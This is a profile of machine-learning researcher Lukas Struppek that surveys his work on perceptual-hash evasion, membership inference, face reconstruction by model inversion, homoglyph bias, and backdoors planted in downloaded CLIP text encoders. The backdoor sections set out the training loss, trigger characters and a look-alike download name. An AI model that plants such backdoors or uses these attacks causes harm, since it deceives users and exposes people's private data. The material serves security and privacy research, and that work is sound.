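# Lukas Struppek: career and research from TU Darmstadt to FAR.AI

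## Studies in Karlsruhe and the start at TU Darmstadt, 2013 to 2021

Lukas Struppek is a German machine-learning researcher who works on the security, privacy and safety of AI models. Since November 2025 he has been a research scientist at FAR.AI, a nonprofit for AI safety research. He describes his work there as focused on the robustness and safety of frontier large language models, the most capable ones available. He took his doctorate at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt), and most of his best-known papers date from his years there.

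According to his *CV*, Struppek studied engineering from 2013 to 2015 at the Baden-Württemberg Cooperative State University (DHBW) in Lörrach, where students divide their time between the classroom and a partner company. He worked at TRUMPF Hüttinger in Freiburg and specialised in international technical sales. He left at his own request, without a degree, and started again at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), where he earned a bachelor's degree in 2018 and a master's in 2020, both with distinction. Both degrees were in industrial engineering and management, a German course of study that combines engineering and computing with economics. His bachelor's thesis was a software engineering project, a small service for synchronising user preferences. Machine learning became a major subject only in his master's, alongside statistics and finance.

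He spent much of his time in Karlsruhe teaching programming. He began in 2016 as a tutor for the introductory Java course, and from 2018, as a research assistant, he supervised about 40 tutors and 700 students. From 2019 to 2021 he also lectured on software engineering at the Karlsruhe branch of DHBW, the university he had left as a student. In a shorter CV, Struppek also lists four years on the board of EduRef, an association that offers courses to refugees, and names his research group at KIT as Applied Technical-Cognitive Systems. J. Marius Zöllner, whom KIT's *Staff* page lists as the group's leader, later became his co-author.

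### Mixtures of experts in image networks

The master's thesis concerned image classifiers, which are models that assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dolphin" or "shark". A classifier gives every class a score, and the class with the highest score is its answer. It learns from training data, here thousands of photographs labeled with the correct class. A training program runs the photographs through the classifier in batches, measures how far the scores are from the correct answers, and adjusts the classifier's parameters (the millions of numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. The researchers then measure its accuracy on photographs they kept out of training.

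In an ordinary network every photograph passes through every part. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one stage of the network with several parallel sub-networks, the experts, and adds a small gate that sends each input to a few of them. The gate in most of the Karlsruhe experiments works as follows. It receives the grids of numbers that the earlier layers produce and averages each grid down to a single value. One further layer turns these averages into a score per expert, and a standard function, the softmax, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The gate keeps the largest weights, usually two, and sets the others to zero. With four experts, the output for an input x is

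F(x) = g₁(x)e₁(x) + g₂(x)e₂(x) + g₃(x)e₃(x) + g₄(x)e₄(x),

where e₁(x) is what the first expert makes of the input and g₁(x) is the weight the gate gives it. Two of the four terms are zero, so the computer need not work them out at all. A network can therefore hold many experts while each image costs only as much as two.

Designs with experts and a gate date from the early 1990s, but the older ones needed a separate dataset for each expert and separate training for the gate. Struppek's thesis, *Embedding Convolutional Mixture of Experts into Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision Tasks*, put the layer inside an image network and trained the whole network together on one dataset. The experts specialised anyway, and KIT's summary of the thesis presents this as a way to understand the network's decisions. The thesis won one of the three awards that KIT's economics faculty gave for master's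 theses in 2022.

The group had already tried using experts to understand the networks that label road scenes for automated cars, in *Using Mixture of Expert Models to Gain Insights Into Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitskaya, Hubschneider and colleagues, 2020). In *Balancing Expert Utilization in Mixture-of-Experts Layers Embedded in CNNs*, Pavlitskaya, Struppek and colleagues (2022) addressed the main practical obstacle, which they call dying experts. Early in training, one expert happens to do slightly better than the rest. The gate sends it more images, so it improves faster and receives even more. Soon the other experts receive almost nothing and stop learning. The four researchers counted an expert as dead once its average weight on the test images fell below 1 percent.

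They compared two remedies, soft and hard constraints. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training error when the gate spreads its weight unevenly. Their own version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split, which is the sum of Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / (1/N)), where Pᵢ is the share of the total weight that each of N experts received in a batch. The sum is zero when all experts have equal shares and reaches ln N, about 1.39 for four experts, when one expert receives all the weight. A hard constraint temporarily switches off an expert that the gate has favoured. In the better of two variants, the training program keeps a running total of how far each expert's weight has been above the average. Once the total passes a threshold, the program sets that expert's weight to zero for the whole next batch so that the others are trained.

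The gains in accuracy were small. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the unmodified network classified 72.6 percent of the test images correctly. With four experts in place of the last convolutional layer in its deepest block, accuracy was 73.5 percent under the running-total rule and 72.3 to 72.4 percent with the soft penalties. Ten experts almost always did worse than four, perhaps because each then received fewer images. The other hard rule, which uses an expert's average weight over all of training, also scored well, but two of the models that the researchers plotted achieved this by giving up most of the mixture, with only two and three experts still in use.

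The more interesting result concerns what the experts learn. It became the focus when the work appeared at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) in 2023 as *Sparsely-Gated MoE Layers for CNN Interpretability*, by Pavlitskaya, Hubschneider, Struppek and Zöllner. The researchers listed the classes for which the gate gave each expert the most weight. In one model with a soft penalty, the top five for one expert were mountain, dolphin, shark, sea and whale. Another had poppies, oranges, roses, tulips and sunflowers, and a third had leopards, forests, porcupines, tigers and mushrooms. No one had specified that dolphins and whales belong together. Similar groups appeared in models with other gates and constraints, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

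The fourth expert in that model handled chairs, telephones, lamps, bottles and cockroaches. Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe a natural clustering of concepts, but the gate seems to sort at least partly by how pictures look, since a cockroach on a plain background looks more like a product photograph than like a tiger in the grass. The gate did tend to give experts more weight on the classes they classified well. Under the soft penalty, the correlation between an expert's weight for a class and its accuracy on that class when working alone was 0.87. Under the running-total rule it was only 0.58, because switching experts off in turn forces all of them to learn a broad range of classes.

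A second test used RetinaNet, a network that finds objects in a scene and draws boxes around them. Here the experts specialised by object size. In one model, a single expert received about 90 percent of the weight for classifying the largest objects and none for the smallest. Models with experts trained from scratch were slightly less accurate, with a detection score of at most 33.7, against 35.0 for the original network. When the researchers started the experts from the original network's parameters instead, the score recovered to 35.1, but the experts specialised less, and none held more than about 55 percent of the weight for the largest objects. Even when the experts specialised clearly, an observer could see which expert handled an image but not what in the image led that expert to its answer.

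The Karlsruhe group has since applied the method to security, without Struppek. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska (spelled Pavlitskaya in the earlier papers), Fan and colleagues (2025) tested such networks against adversarial attacks, which are slight changes to an image's pixels meant to make a classifier get it wrong. One expert layer deep in the network made it harder to fool, provided that the training data also included attacked images. The problem of dying experts recurred under one common balancing penalty, with most inputs still going to a few experts. Those few received most of the training against attacks, and some of them withstood attacks better alone than the full network did. *Robust Experts* also shows that the 2022 penalty equals the negative entropy of the weights plus a constant, so the two penalties should train a network identically. It nevertheless reports different results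 for them, presumably because of different settings or chance.

### Darmstadt: one professor, three institutions

In 2021 Struppek moved to TU Darmstadt as a doctoral student in the Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AIML) Lab. Kristian Kersting, who has held a chair in Darmstadt since 2017 and won the first German AI Award in 2019, heads the lab. He lists his main research interests as deep probabilistic learning and the combination of logic with probability. Security is not among them, so the papers on attacks were a somewhat separate line of work within the lab.

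Kersting also holds leading posts at two other institutions connected with this work. The Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence (hessian.AI), of which he is founding co-director, is a joint institution of 13 universities in the state of Hesse. It was founded on 31 August 2020 (TU Darmstadt, *AI Centre Hesse established on 31 August 2020*, 2020). According to TU Darmstadt's *Founding of the Hesse Centre for Artificial Intelligence*, the state promised 20 additional professorships and 38 million euros for them over five years. The main site was to be in Darmstadt, with Kersting and the computer scientist Mira Mezini as spokespeople. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) is a national research organisation that did not yet have a Darmstadt laboratory when Struppek arrived. DFKI's *Strengthening basic AI research* (2022) announced the laboratory in June 2022 and promised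 close cooperation with hessian.AI. Kersting has headed DFKI's department for the Foundations of Systems AI there since 2022. Struppek joined that department in 2024 while still a doctoral student, so he worked under Kersting at both DFKI and TU Darmstadt.

The overlap makes it easy to credit a paper to the wrong institution. On Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting's 2023 poster for *Rickrolling the Artist*, a paper on hidden functions in image generators, Struppek and Hintersdorf list only TU Darmstadt. Kersting also lists the university's Centre for Cognitive Science, hessian.AI and DFKI.

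### The collaborators

Struppek's most important co-author is Dominik Hintersdorf, who studied computer science at TU Darmstadt and began his doctorate in the AIML Lab in 2021, the same year as Struppek. The two are marked as joint lead authors on several papers, and the order of their names doesn't show who did more. For a 2024 study of image generators, Struppek's own list, *Publications*, has Struppek first on the workshop version and Hintersdorf first on the conference version. Hintersdorf defended his thesis, on privacy risks in vision and multi-modal models (models that handle, for instance, both images and text), on 2 July 2025. Since 2025 he has been a senior research scientist in Kersting's DFKI department and a researcher at the university lab.

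Struppek's other co-authors vary by subject. Daniel Neider co-authored the work on image scanning and a later paper on removing people's names and faces from models. Felix Friedrich, Manuel Brack and Patrick Schramowski all co-authored the papers on bias in image generators and others on steering their output. Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, co-authored the study of how image generators store their training pictures.

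Struppek also worked with Frieder Uhlig and others outside this circle to train a language-processing network to recognise fragments of blacklisted files, a routine problem in digital forensics. The network was 93 percent accurate on their collection of JavaScript files, compared with 50 percent for TLSH, a conventional matching tool. He worked with Domenique Zipperling, Simeon Allmendinger and Niklas Kühl on a way for several parties, such as hospitals, to train an image generator together without sharing their raw data.

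### Why researchers attack models

Most of the Darmstadt papers describe attacks. Struppek writes on his university page that he studies attacks "to understand and mitigate the resulting threats to safety and privacy."

Part of the reasoning is that a classifier's parameters can retain traces of the photographs it was trained on, even if a company publishes only the model and keeps the photographs secret. If the classes are people and the training data are their faces, an outsider with access to the model may be able to find out whether a certain photograph was in the training data, or to reconstruct roughly what one of the people looks like. The model's ordinary behaviour does not show how much information leaks, so the practical way to find out is to try to extract it.

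Generative models raise the same worry more directly because, unlike classifiers, which return scores, they produce images or text that resemble their training data and sometimes nearly copy a training picture. Many image generators also contain parts that their makers downloaded from someone else and that a stranger may have tampered with. In their overview of the risks of open-source models, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting give the example of a harmless-looking model with a hidden function that makes a self-driving car ignore other vehicles. Routine tests would miss the function because it activates only when a specific trigger appears.

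Attacks also provide a way to test defences. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and a developer can repeat it after a repair to see whether the repair works. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a defence works, because a cleverer attacker may still break a defence that has stopped every known attack.

Publishing an attack also makes it available to people who want to use it. The 2023 poster states that planting a hidden function in an image generator takes less than two minutes, and it gives the web address of the code. It also shows the same technique used for protection, to make a generator ignore words for nudity and violence.

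## Research on image scanning and leaks from classifiers, 2021 to 2024

### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child sexual abuse material before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The check used NeuralHash, a form of perceptual hashing, which turns an image into a short code that should stay the same when someone slightly alters the image. The phone would compare each photo's code with an encrypted list of codes from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and other child protection organisations. Apple said this would find illegal images without exposing anyone's other photos, and put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. Apple's staff would review an account's matches only after it had about 30.

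NeuralHash first uses a neural network with 1.8 million parameters to reduce the image to 128 numbers that describe its visual features. It then computes 96 weighted sums of these numbers and records only whether each sum is positive or negative, which gives the 96-bit code. Anyone who has the network can calculate how each pixel affects each sum, and so find small changes to the image that would flip a sum's sign. Apple could not keep the network secret because a scanner that runs on the user's device has to include it.

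Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac and tested whether they could force false matches. They used the codes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the list of illegal images, then altered 10,000 unrelated photographs to try to give each one a code on the list. They succeeded with 90.8 percent. Some of the altered photographs have visible patches of colour, but many look almost unchanged. An attacker could send such pictures to innocent people to get them flagged, and a government could spread them among its opponents' supporters to find out who saves them. The test was somewhat easier than a real attack, because the researchers always aimed for the listed code closest to the photograph's own, and a real attacker would first have to obtain codes from the true list.

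Missed matches were much easier to produce. The researchers changed at least one bit of the code for every one of the 10,000 photographs, with alterations that a viewer would hardly notice. When they changed as few pixels as possible, they succeeded with 98.2 percent of the photographs and needed only about 21 pixels on average. They could also flip more than half of the bits in every photograph's code with a modest loss of image quality. Ordinary edits, which require neither the network nor any technical skill, flipped between about 1 and 37 percent of the bits, depending on the edit. Moderate compression changed only about 2 percent.

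The codes also revealed some information about what the pictures showed. The team trained a small network to guess which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to from its 96-bit code alone. The network was right 4.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing, and 52 percent of the time for pictures of websites. This is too unreliable to reveal what a single photo shows, but the codes of a whole collection could show roughly what kinds of pictures a person keeps.

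The paper concludes that deep perceptual hashing is "generally not ready for robust client-side scanning" and that companies should not install such systems. Better training might make the network harder to fool, but the phone's owner would still have a copy to experiment on. Whoever controls the list could also add political material to it without users noticing. Apple also planned to guard against false matches by computing a second hash on its servers, where attackers could not examine it. Struppek and colleagues accept that this would help, but point out that the company must then be able to read the images, which undermines the promise of privacy. The second check would also not catch images that the first one missed. A shorter version of the study, *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash*, won the best paper award at ConPro 2022, a workshop on technology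 and consumer protection.

Apple said at the time that the extracted network was not the final version. After protests from privacy groups and security researchers, it postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it explained that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands for wider surveillance, much as its critics had argued. Apple has kept a milder form of on-device scanning, which detects nudity in pictures on children's phones and warns the child without reporting anything to Apple. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities require providers to search for abuse material. The EU's member governments dropped this requirement from their negotiating position in November 2025, so scanning was still voluntary as 2026 began.

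### Overconfidence and membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given item was in a model's training data. Such an attack might worry a hospital's patients or help a photographer prove that a company had trained on stolen pictures. The simplest attacks use the classifier's scores, which add up to one and look like probabilities. The top score tends to be higher for photographs the classifier was trained on, so the attacker sets a threshold and counts every photograph with a top score above it as a member. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains a similar classifier, called a shadow model, on their own data, so they know which photographs were used in training.

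This fails if the classifier is also confident about photographs it was not trained on, and modern networks often are. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, tested three such attacks on classifiers for everyday objects and dog breeds. Against the standard dog classifier, the threshold attack detected 84 percent of the training photographs but wrongly flagged 39 percent of new ones. These false alarms had an average top score of 0.9985, so a stricter threshold could not easily have removed them. Photographs from other collections, computer-generated dogs and even random noise also caused false alarms. The paper includes a proof that, for a common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the top score towards one. This is an extreme case, because real pixels have a limited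 range, but it shows that a high score does not necessarily mean the classifier was trained on the input.

Such error rates matter most when few of the photographs tested were in the training data. If 1,000 of 100,000 photographs were, the attack would, at the rates above, correctly flag about 840 and wrongly flag about 38,600, so only about 2 percent of the flagged photographs would have been in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had overestimated the threat because they ignored overconfidence and tested attacks only on photographs from the same source as the training data.

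They also found that correcting the overconfidence makes the attack work better. When they trained the dog classifier with label smoothing, a standard technique that discourages extreme scores, its accuracy on new photographs rose from 59.7 to 64.7 percent. The attack's false alarms fell from 39 to 24 percent, and it still found 82 percent of the members. Another common technique, a penalty on large parameters, protected the members better but reduced accuracy to 48 percent.

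The claim that the threat was overestimated holds for the simple attacks of the time, but not for membership inference in general. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues also criticised the usual tests for not showing false alarms, but they built a stronger attack. It compares the classifier's confidence on a photograph with that of many shadow models, some trained with that photograph and some without it. This corrects for photographs that are easy for any model to classify. At low rates of false alarm, the attack detected about ten times as many training photographs as earlier ones.

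### Reconstructing faces with Plug & Play Attacks

A model inversion attack is an attempt to reconstruct what a class looks like, such as one person's face, from a trained classifier. An attacker can start from random pixels and adjust them until the classifier's score for that person is high, but with modern networks this produces meaningless patterns. Since 2020, researchers have therefore used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image, and adjusted those numbers instead of the pixels.

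Several earlier attacks needed a new generator, or at least lengthy additional training, for each classifier. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) instead reused StyleGAN2, a ready-made generator that anyone could download, against multiple face classifiers. The attacker needs a full copy of the classifier but none of its training photographs and no names. In his doctoral defence talk, *Understanding and Mitigating Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Struppek presented this work as an example of attackers using generative AI as a tool.

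The attack starts with 2,000 random faces and keeps the 200 that the classifier scores highest for the chosen person. It then adjusts each face in small steps, using the classifier to calculate which changes would raise the score. Before each step it crops the image at random, so that a face can't score well just because of an accidental pattern in a few pixels.

The size of each correction depends on the loss, the number that the search is trying to reduce. Earlier attacks used the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the classifier's score for the target person. Its slope with respect to the classifier's raw output for that person (the value before conversion into a probability) is

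p − 1.

At p = 0.5 the slope is −0.5, but at p = 0.99 it is only −0.01. The search almost stops once the score is high, even if the face still looks wrong. This is the problem of vanishing gradients. Struppek and colleagues replaced the loss with the Poincaré distance, which comes from the geometry of curved spaces:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))).

Here u is the list of raw outputs, scaled so that their absolute values add up to one, and v is the target, with 0.9999 for the chosen person and zero for everyone else. As u approaches length one, the denominator approaches zero and the distance changes steeply. The search therefore still receives strong corrections when the score is already high.

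At the end, nearly all 200 faces have high scores, including some that look nothing like the person. The attack therefore crops each face in 100 random ways and keeps the 50 faces with the highest average score. Good reconstructions still score close to 1 after cropping, while the scores of misleading ones drop.

The main comparison used FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 actors and actresses. The researchers trained a separate classifier on the same photographs and counted how often it recognised the intended person in the reconstructions. It did so for 88.5 percent of the images from Plug & Play Attacks, compared with 61.6, 13.1 and 5.7 percent for three earlier methods. Those methods were designed for small images and generators trained on photographs much like the private ones, so this test was harder for them. However, the strongest of them used the same generator as Plug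 & Play Attacks, and it took at least 35 minutes per person, while Plug & Play Attacks took about five.

The success rate against larger classifiers was 93 to 95 percent on FaceScrub and 73 to 83 percent on CelebA, another collection of celebrity photographs. It fell to 73 to 80 percent on FaceScrub and 31 to 40 percent on CelebA when the generator was trained on faces from works of art. The new loss and the final selection contributed most. In one test, success dropped from 94 to 76 percent with the old loss and to 80 percent without the final selection.

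These rates probably overstate how many faces a person would recognise. The separate classifier learned the same task from the same photographs as the target classifier, so the same patterns may fool both. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) collected images from Plug & Play Attacks that did not resemble the target person. The usual kind of evaluation classifier still accepted 89 percent of them, compared with 0.9 percent of real portraits of strangers paired with random names. They found high rates of false success across 27 combinations of attack, classifier and data. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages, because Plug & Play Attacks also produced the images closest to the real photographs as measured by FaceNet, a separately trained face comparison network.

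### Label smoothing as a risk and a defence

The membership study had shown that label smoothing can expose training data. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, examined its effect on model inversion. In ordinary training, the target for each photograph is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, the targets become

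correct class: 1 − α + α/K

every other class: α/K.

With ten classes and a smoothing factor α of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, so training stops rewarding the classifier for raising the correct score beyond 0.91. The factor can also be negative. With α = −0.05, the targets are 1.045 and −0.005, which no probabilities can match. Training with these targets keeps pushing the other classes' scores closer to zero, which makes the classifier extremely confident. To keep training stable, the researchers started without smoothing and introduced the negative factor gradually.

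A small example with points on a plane shows why smoothing might matter. After positive smoothing, the classifier was confident only near its training points, so a simple inversion attack that searched for high confidence ended 0.65 from one of them, compared with 3.23 with ordinary labels. After negative smoothing, the classifier was confident almost everywhere, and the attack stopped soon after crossing into the target class, far from any training point.

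The same pattern appeared when Struppek and colleagues ran Plug & Play Attacks against face classifiers:

| Training | FaceScrub: classifier accuracy | FaceScrub: attack success | CelebA: classifier accuracy | CelebA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 94.9% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Positive smoothing (α = 0.1) | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| Negative smoothing (α = −0.05) | 91.5% | 14.3% | 83.6% | 26.4% |

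Positive smoothing barely changed the attack's success on FaceScrub, where it was already near its maximum, but the reconstructions contained more information. A new classifier trained only on them recognised 71 percent of the real photographs, up from 61 percent. The effect was larger when the classifier had few photographs of each person to learn from. Negative smoothing reduced accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on both collections and made the scores less useful as probabilities. BiDO, the better of two existing defences in the comparison, reduced accuracy more, and the attack still had success rates of 45 and 64 percent.

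Struppek and colleagues attributed most of the protection to negative smoothing's effect on the attack's search. Against a classifier trained this way, the corrections kept changing direction from one step to the next, sometimes reversing. This explains why the attack failed, but not whether the information was gone or only harder to find. They also asked whether an attacker could adapt.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) examines a different setting, in which a device and a server each run part of a network and an attacker tries to recover the specific input image. Negative smoothing made almost no difference there, with an average squared error of 0.1695 with it and 0.1693 without it.

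The more direct test came in October 2026 with Smith, Torp and Breuer's *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, which kept the generator of Plug & Play Attacks but made the search steps ten times larger and changed the loss. One of the replacement losses uses negative smoothing, taken from the defence. With ten classes and α = −0.05, its slope is p − 1.045, which is still −0.045 when p reaches 1, so the corrections never vanish.

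On FaceScrub, the adapted attack raised the success rate against negative smoothing from 10.5 to 69.2 percent, so most of the apparent protection had come from the standard attack's failure to search well. Against the undefended FaceScrub classifier, the adapted attack reached 96.9 percent. On CelebA, it raised the rate against negative smoothing only from 34.0 to 35.9 percent, compared with a rise from 45.9 to 69.5 percent against an undefended classifier. Negative smoothing therefore still reduced leakage on both datasets, but it protects much less than the 2023 results suggested, and a better attack might weaken it further.

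Smith and colleagues also investigated whether classifiers that resist adversarial attacks leak more information. In *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (2023), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues had used an image generator to vary one trait at a time in photographs of strangers, then compared the classifier's scores for the altered images. The scores revealed a person's gender or whether they wore glasses in about 94 percent of cases, racial appearance in 84 percent and hair colour in 82 percent. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks leaked more, with gender inferred correctly for 96.6 percent of people, compared with 93.1 percent without that training.

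In July 2026, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* reported that, conversely, with three defences against model inversion, including BiDO, classifiers that leaked less were more easily fooled by slight changes to an image. This is likely because robust classifiers rely on visible features such as eyes and hair, which an attacker also needs to produce a recognisable face. Smith and colleagues found that the relationship also holds, though less closely, for newer defences, including negative smoothing.

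They also found that the usual measure can understate leakage. When they replaced the evaluation classifier with one trained to resist adversarial attacks, the measured success of the standard attack against a similarly robust FaceScrub classifier rose from 43 to 90 percent on the same images. Against the undefended classifier, it fell from 82 to 46 percent. It is still an open question whether any practical defence can reduce reconstruction without making a classifier easier to fool.

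## Research on bias, backdoors and memorization in image generators, 2022 to 2025

### How a prompt becomes a picture

A text-to-image system has two main parts, a text encoder and a diffusion model. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. The diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. At every step, a neural network predicts which part of the picture is noise. The embedding guides this prediction through cross-attention layers, which control how strongly each word influences each region of the picture. The starting noise depends on a number called the seed, so the same prompt normally gives a different picture for each seed.

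Most of the Darmstadt experiments used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from 2022. The researchers mainly tested versions that contain the text encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet. CLIP also has an image encoder, and the model is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Researchers compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Because the text encoder is a separate component, anyone can replace it without retraining the rest of the generator. The Darmstadt researchers did this both to attack image generators and to repair them.

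### Cultural bias from a single character

In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues gave OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 the prompt "A city in bright sunshine", and it produced cities in various architectural styles. When they replaced the Latin A with the Greek capital alpha, a homoglyph (a character that looks like another but has a different computer code), the pictures showed traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four looked like Athens. With the Scandinavian Å, whose ring a careful reader would notice, the cities lay by the water and resembled Bergen or Trondheim.

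The altered letter was only an article, so the meaning of the sentence had not changed. The effect also appeared in images of people. When the researchers replaced the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a Korean, Indian or Arabic character, DALL-E 2 produced women with matching facial features, clothes and jewellery, often close to a stereotype.

To measure the effect, they wrote ten prompts each about people, buildings and other subjects such as food and religion. They generated pictures with and without a homoglyph from the same seeds in Stable Diffusion. A separate CLIP model then compared each picture with a version of the prompt that named the culture, such as "A small Greek town". If s is the similarity without the homoglyph and s′ the similarity with it, then

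Relative Bias = average of (s′ − s) / s.

A rise in similarity from 0.20 to 0.30, for example, is a Relative Bias of 50 percent. The Greek letter mainly affected images of buildings, while the Korean and African characters strongly affected images of people. The Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect overall.

Struppek and colleagues traced the cause to the text encoder. It gives characters from the same script similar embeddings, and the difference between a Korean and a Latin character's embedding points towards Korean culture. When the researchers added this difference to the embedding of an English prompt with no foreign characters, the pictures changed in the same way. They also found statistically significant associations between all five scripts they examined and the corresponding cultures, but none in a version of CLIP trained on text in a hundred languages. The associations probably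 arise because foreign characters are rare in mostly English training data and occur mainly in captions about the places where people use them.

Their remedy, homoglyph unlearning, trains one copy of the text encoder (the student) using a second, fixed copy (the teacher). The student learns to match the teacher's embeddings on ordinary prompts, and to give a prompt with a homoglyph the embedding that the teacher gives the same prompt in Latin letters. After 500 training steps, five homoglyphs had lost almost all their effect. Image quality barely changed, with the FID score (a standard measure in which lower is better) rising from 17.05 to 17.22.

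The retraining covers only the characters on the researchers' list. Blocking all non-Latin characters would be simpler, but it would stop people from writing names and places in their own script. The problem is also smaller in practice than in the examples, because the effect can fade in longer prompts or when the prompt specifies a conflicting detail, such as a hair colour. Struppek and colleagues suggest that some users may even welcome the effect, since the generators otherwise favour Western, especially American, scenes. The work won a best paper award at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024.

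Struppek also co-authored two papers on steering image generators. *SEGA* (2023), led by Manuel Brack, lets a user push an image towards or away from a chosen concept during denoising. *Fair Diffusion* (2024), led by Felix Friedrich, lets a user change the proportions of groups, such as men and women, in the generated images without retraining the model.

### Backdoors in downloaded text encoders

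The homoglyph bias arose by accident from the training data. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek and colleagues deliberately built this kind of effect into an encoder as a hidden function, known as a backdoor. The title refers to an internet prank in which a link unexpectedly leads to a Rick Astley music video. In the paper's main example, a user asks for a boat on a lake, but the generator produces a picture of Rick Astley because one "o" in the prompt is Cyrillic.

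An attacker downloads the real CLIP encoder, plants the backdoor and publishes the result under a similar name, so that others use it by mistake. Struppek's defence slides show a line of code that loads the encoder from "openAl", with a lower-case L in place of the I. The attacker needs only a collection of English sentences, not CLIP's training data or any knowledge of the victim's system.

The training again uses a fixed teacher and a student, and the homoglyph remedy was in fact modelled on this attack. The student has two aims, which the training program combines in one loss:

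L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor.

The utility loss measures how far the student's embeddings of clean prompts are from the teacher's. Minimizing it preserves the encoder's normal behaviour, so that users don't notice the backdoor. The backdoor loss, weighted by β = 0.1, measures how far the student's embedding of a prompt with the trigger is from the teacher's embedding of the attacker's target prompt. In one variant, the target is a fixed sentence that replaces the user's whole prompt. In the other, it is the user's prompt with an added attribute, such as "black-and-white photo", so that only the style changes.

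Both variants worked on Stable Diffusion, usually with a single altered character as the trigger. Emojis and ordinary words also served as triggers. The researchers planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, and the triggers still reliably produced the intended content. The encoder's accuracy at classifying photographs fell only slightly from 69.8 percent. One encoder with 32 backdoors also worked unchanged in an image search engine, where the triggers brought up pictures close to the attacker's targets.

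The attack sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the picture, and style changes could fail on subjects with a very distinctive look, such as celebrities. It also requires the trigger to be in the prompt. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could insert it through a website that offers to improve people's prompts. They tested only CLIP and Stable Diffusion, but expected other systems to be similarly vulnerable.

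Later work found that the backdoor is easier to notice than these tests suggested. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) planted a backdoor for black-and-white pictures and then asked for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger. The picture came out in colour. On average, the backdoor shifted the embeddings of 120 trigger-free prompts related to the target style 9.4 times as far as those of neutral prompts. For a backdoor that produced dogs, the ratio was only 1.5. The original tests had averaged over general captions, few of which mention any particular style, so the damage hardly affected the scores. A user who often asks for the target style might notice the problem.

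### Making a model forget names and faces

CLIP's training data included photographs of real people with their names in the captions. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2024), led by Hintersdorf, introduced the identity inference attack, which tests whether a particular person was in that data. The attacker shows CLIP several photographs of the person along with a long list of possible names. If CLIP picks the right name most often, the person was almost certainly in the training data.

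In *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) trained a student encoder to treat a person's name, the backdoor trigger, as a neutral word such as "human". An extra penalty kept the encoder's parameters close to the original ones. The researchers chose celebrities whom the identity inference attack had identified, and removed up to 64 names at once. Afterwards the attack identified none of them. Accuracy at classifying photographs fell by 0.05 percentage points with the penalty and 0.68 without it.

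Faces were harder to remove than names, which are always spelled the same way. A face changes with angle, light and age, and the embeddings of different faces lie close together. The researchers used about 30 photographs of each person to train the image encoder to give every picture of that person the average embedding of many different faces. This fully blocked the attack for one or two people, but the attack began to succeed again with more people. Removing 64 faces also lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. When the researchers changed both encoders, the attack failed for every number of people they tested.

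A simple filter could also block names, but its developers would have to distribute the list of names with the model, which would reveal who had asked to be forgotten. The backdoor avoids this, but it covers only the exact name. Hintersdorf and colleagues expect that "Terminator" could still bring up Arnold Schwarzenegger if only the text encoder has been changed. The method also leaves an image generator's diffusion model unchanged, so anyone running an open-weight generator could restore OpenAI's original encoder, which is public, and ask for the person by name.

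### Detecting hidden triggers

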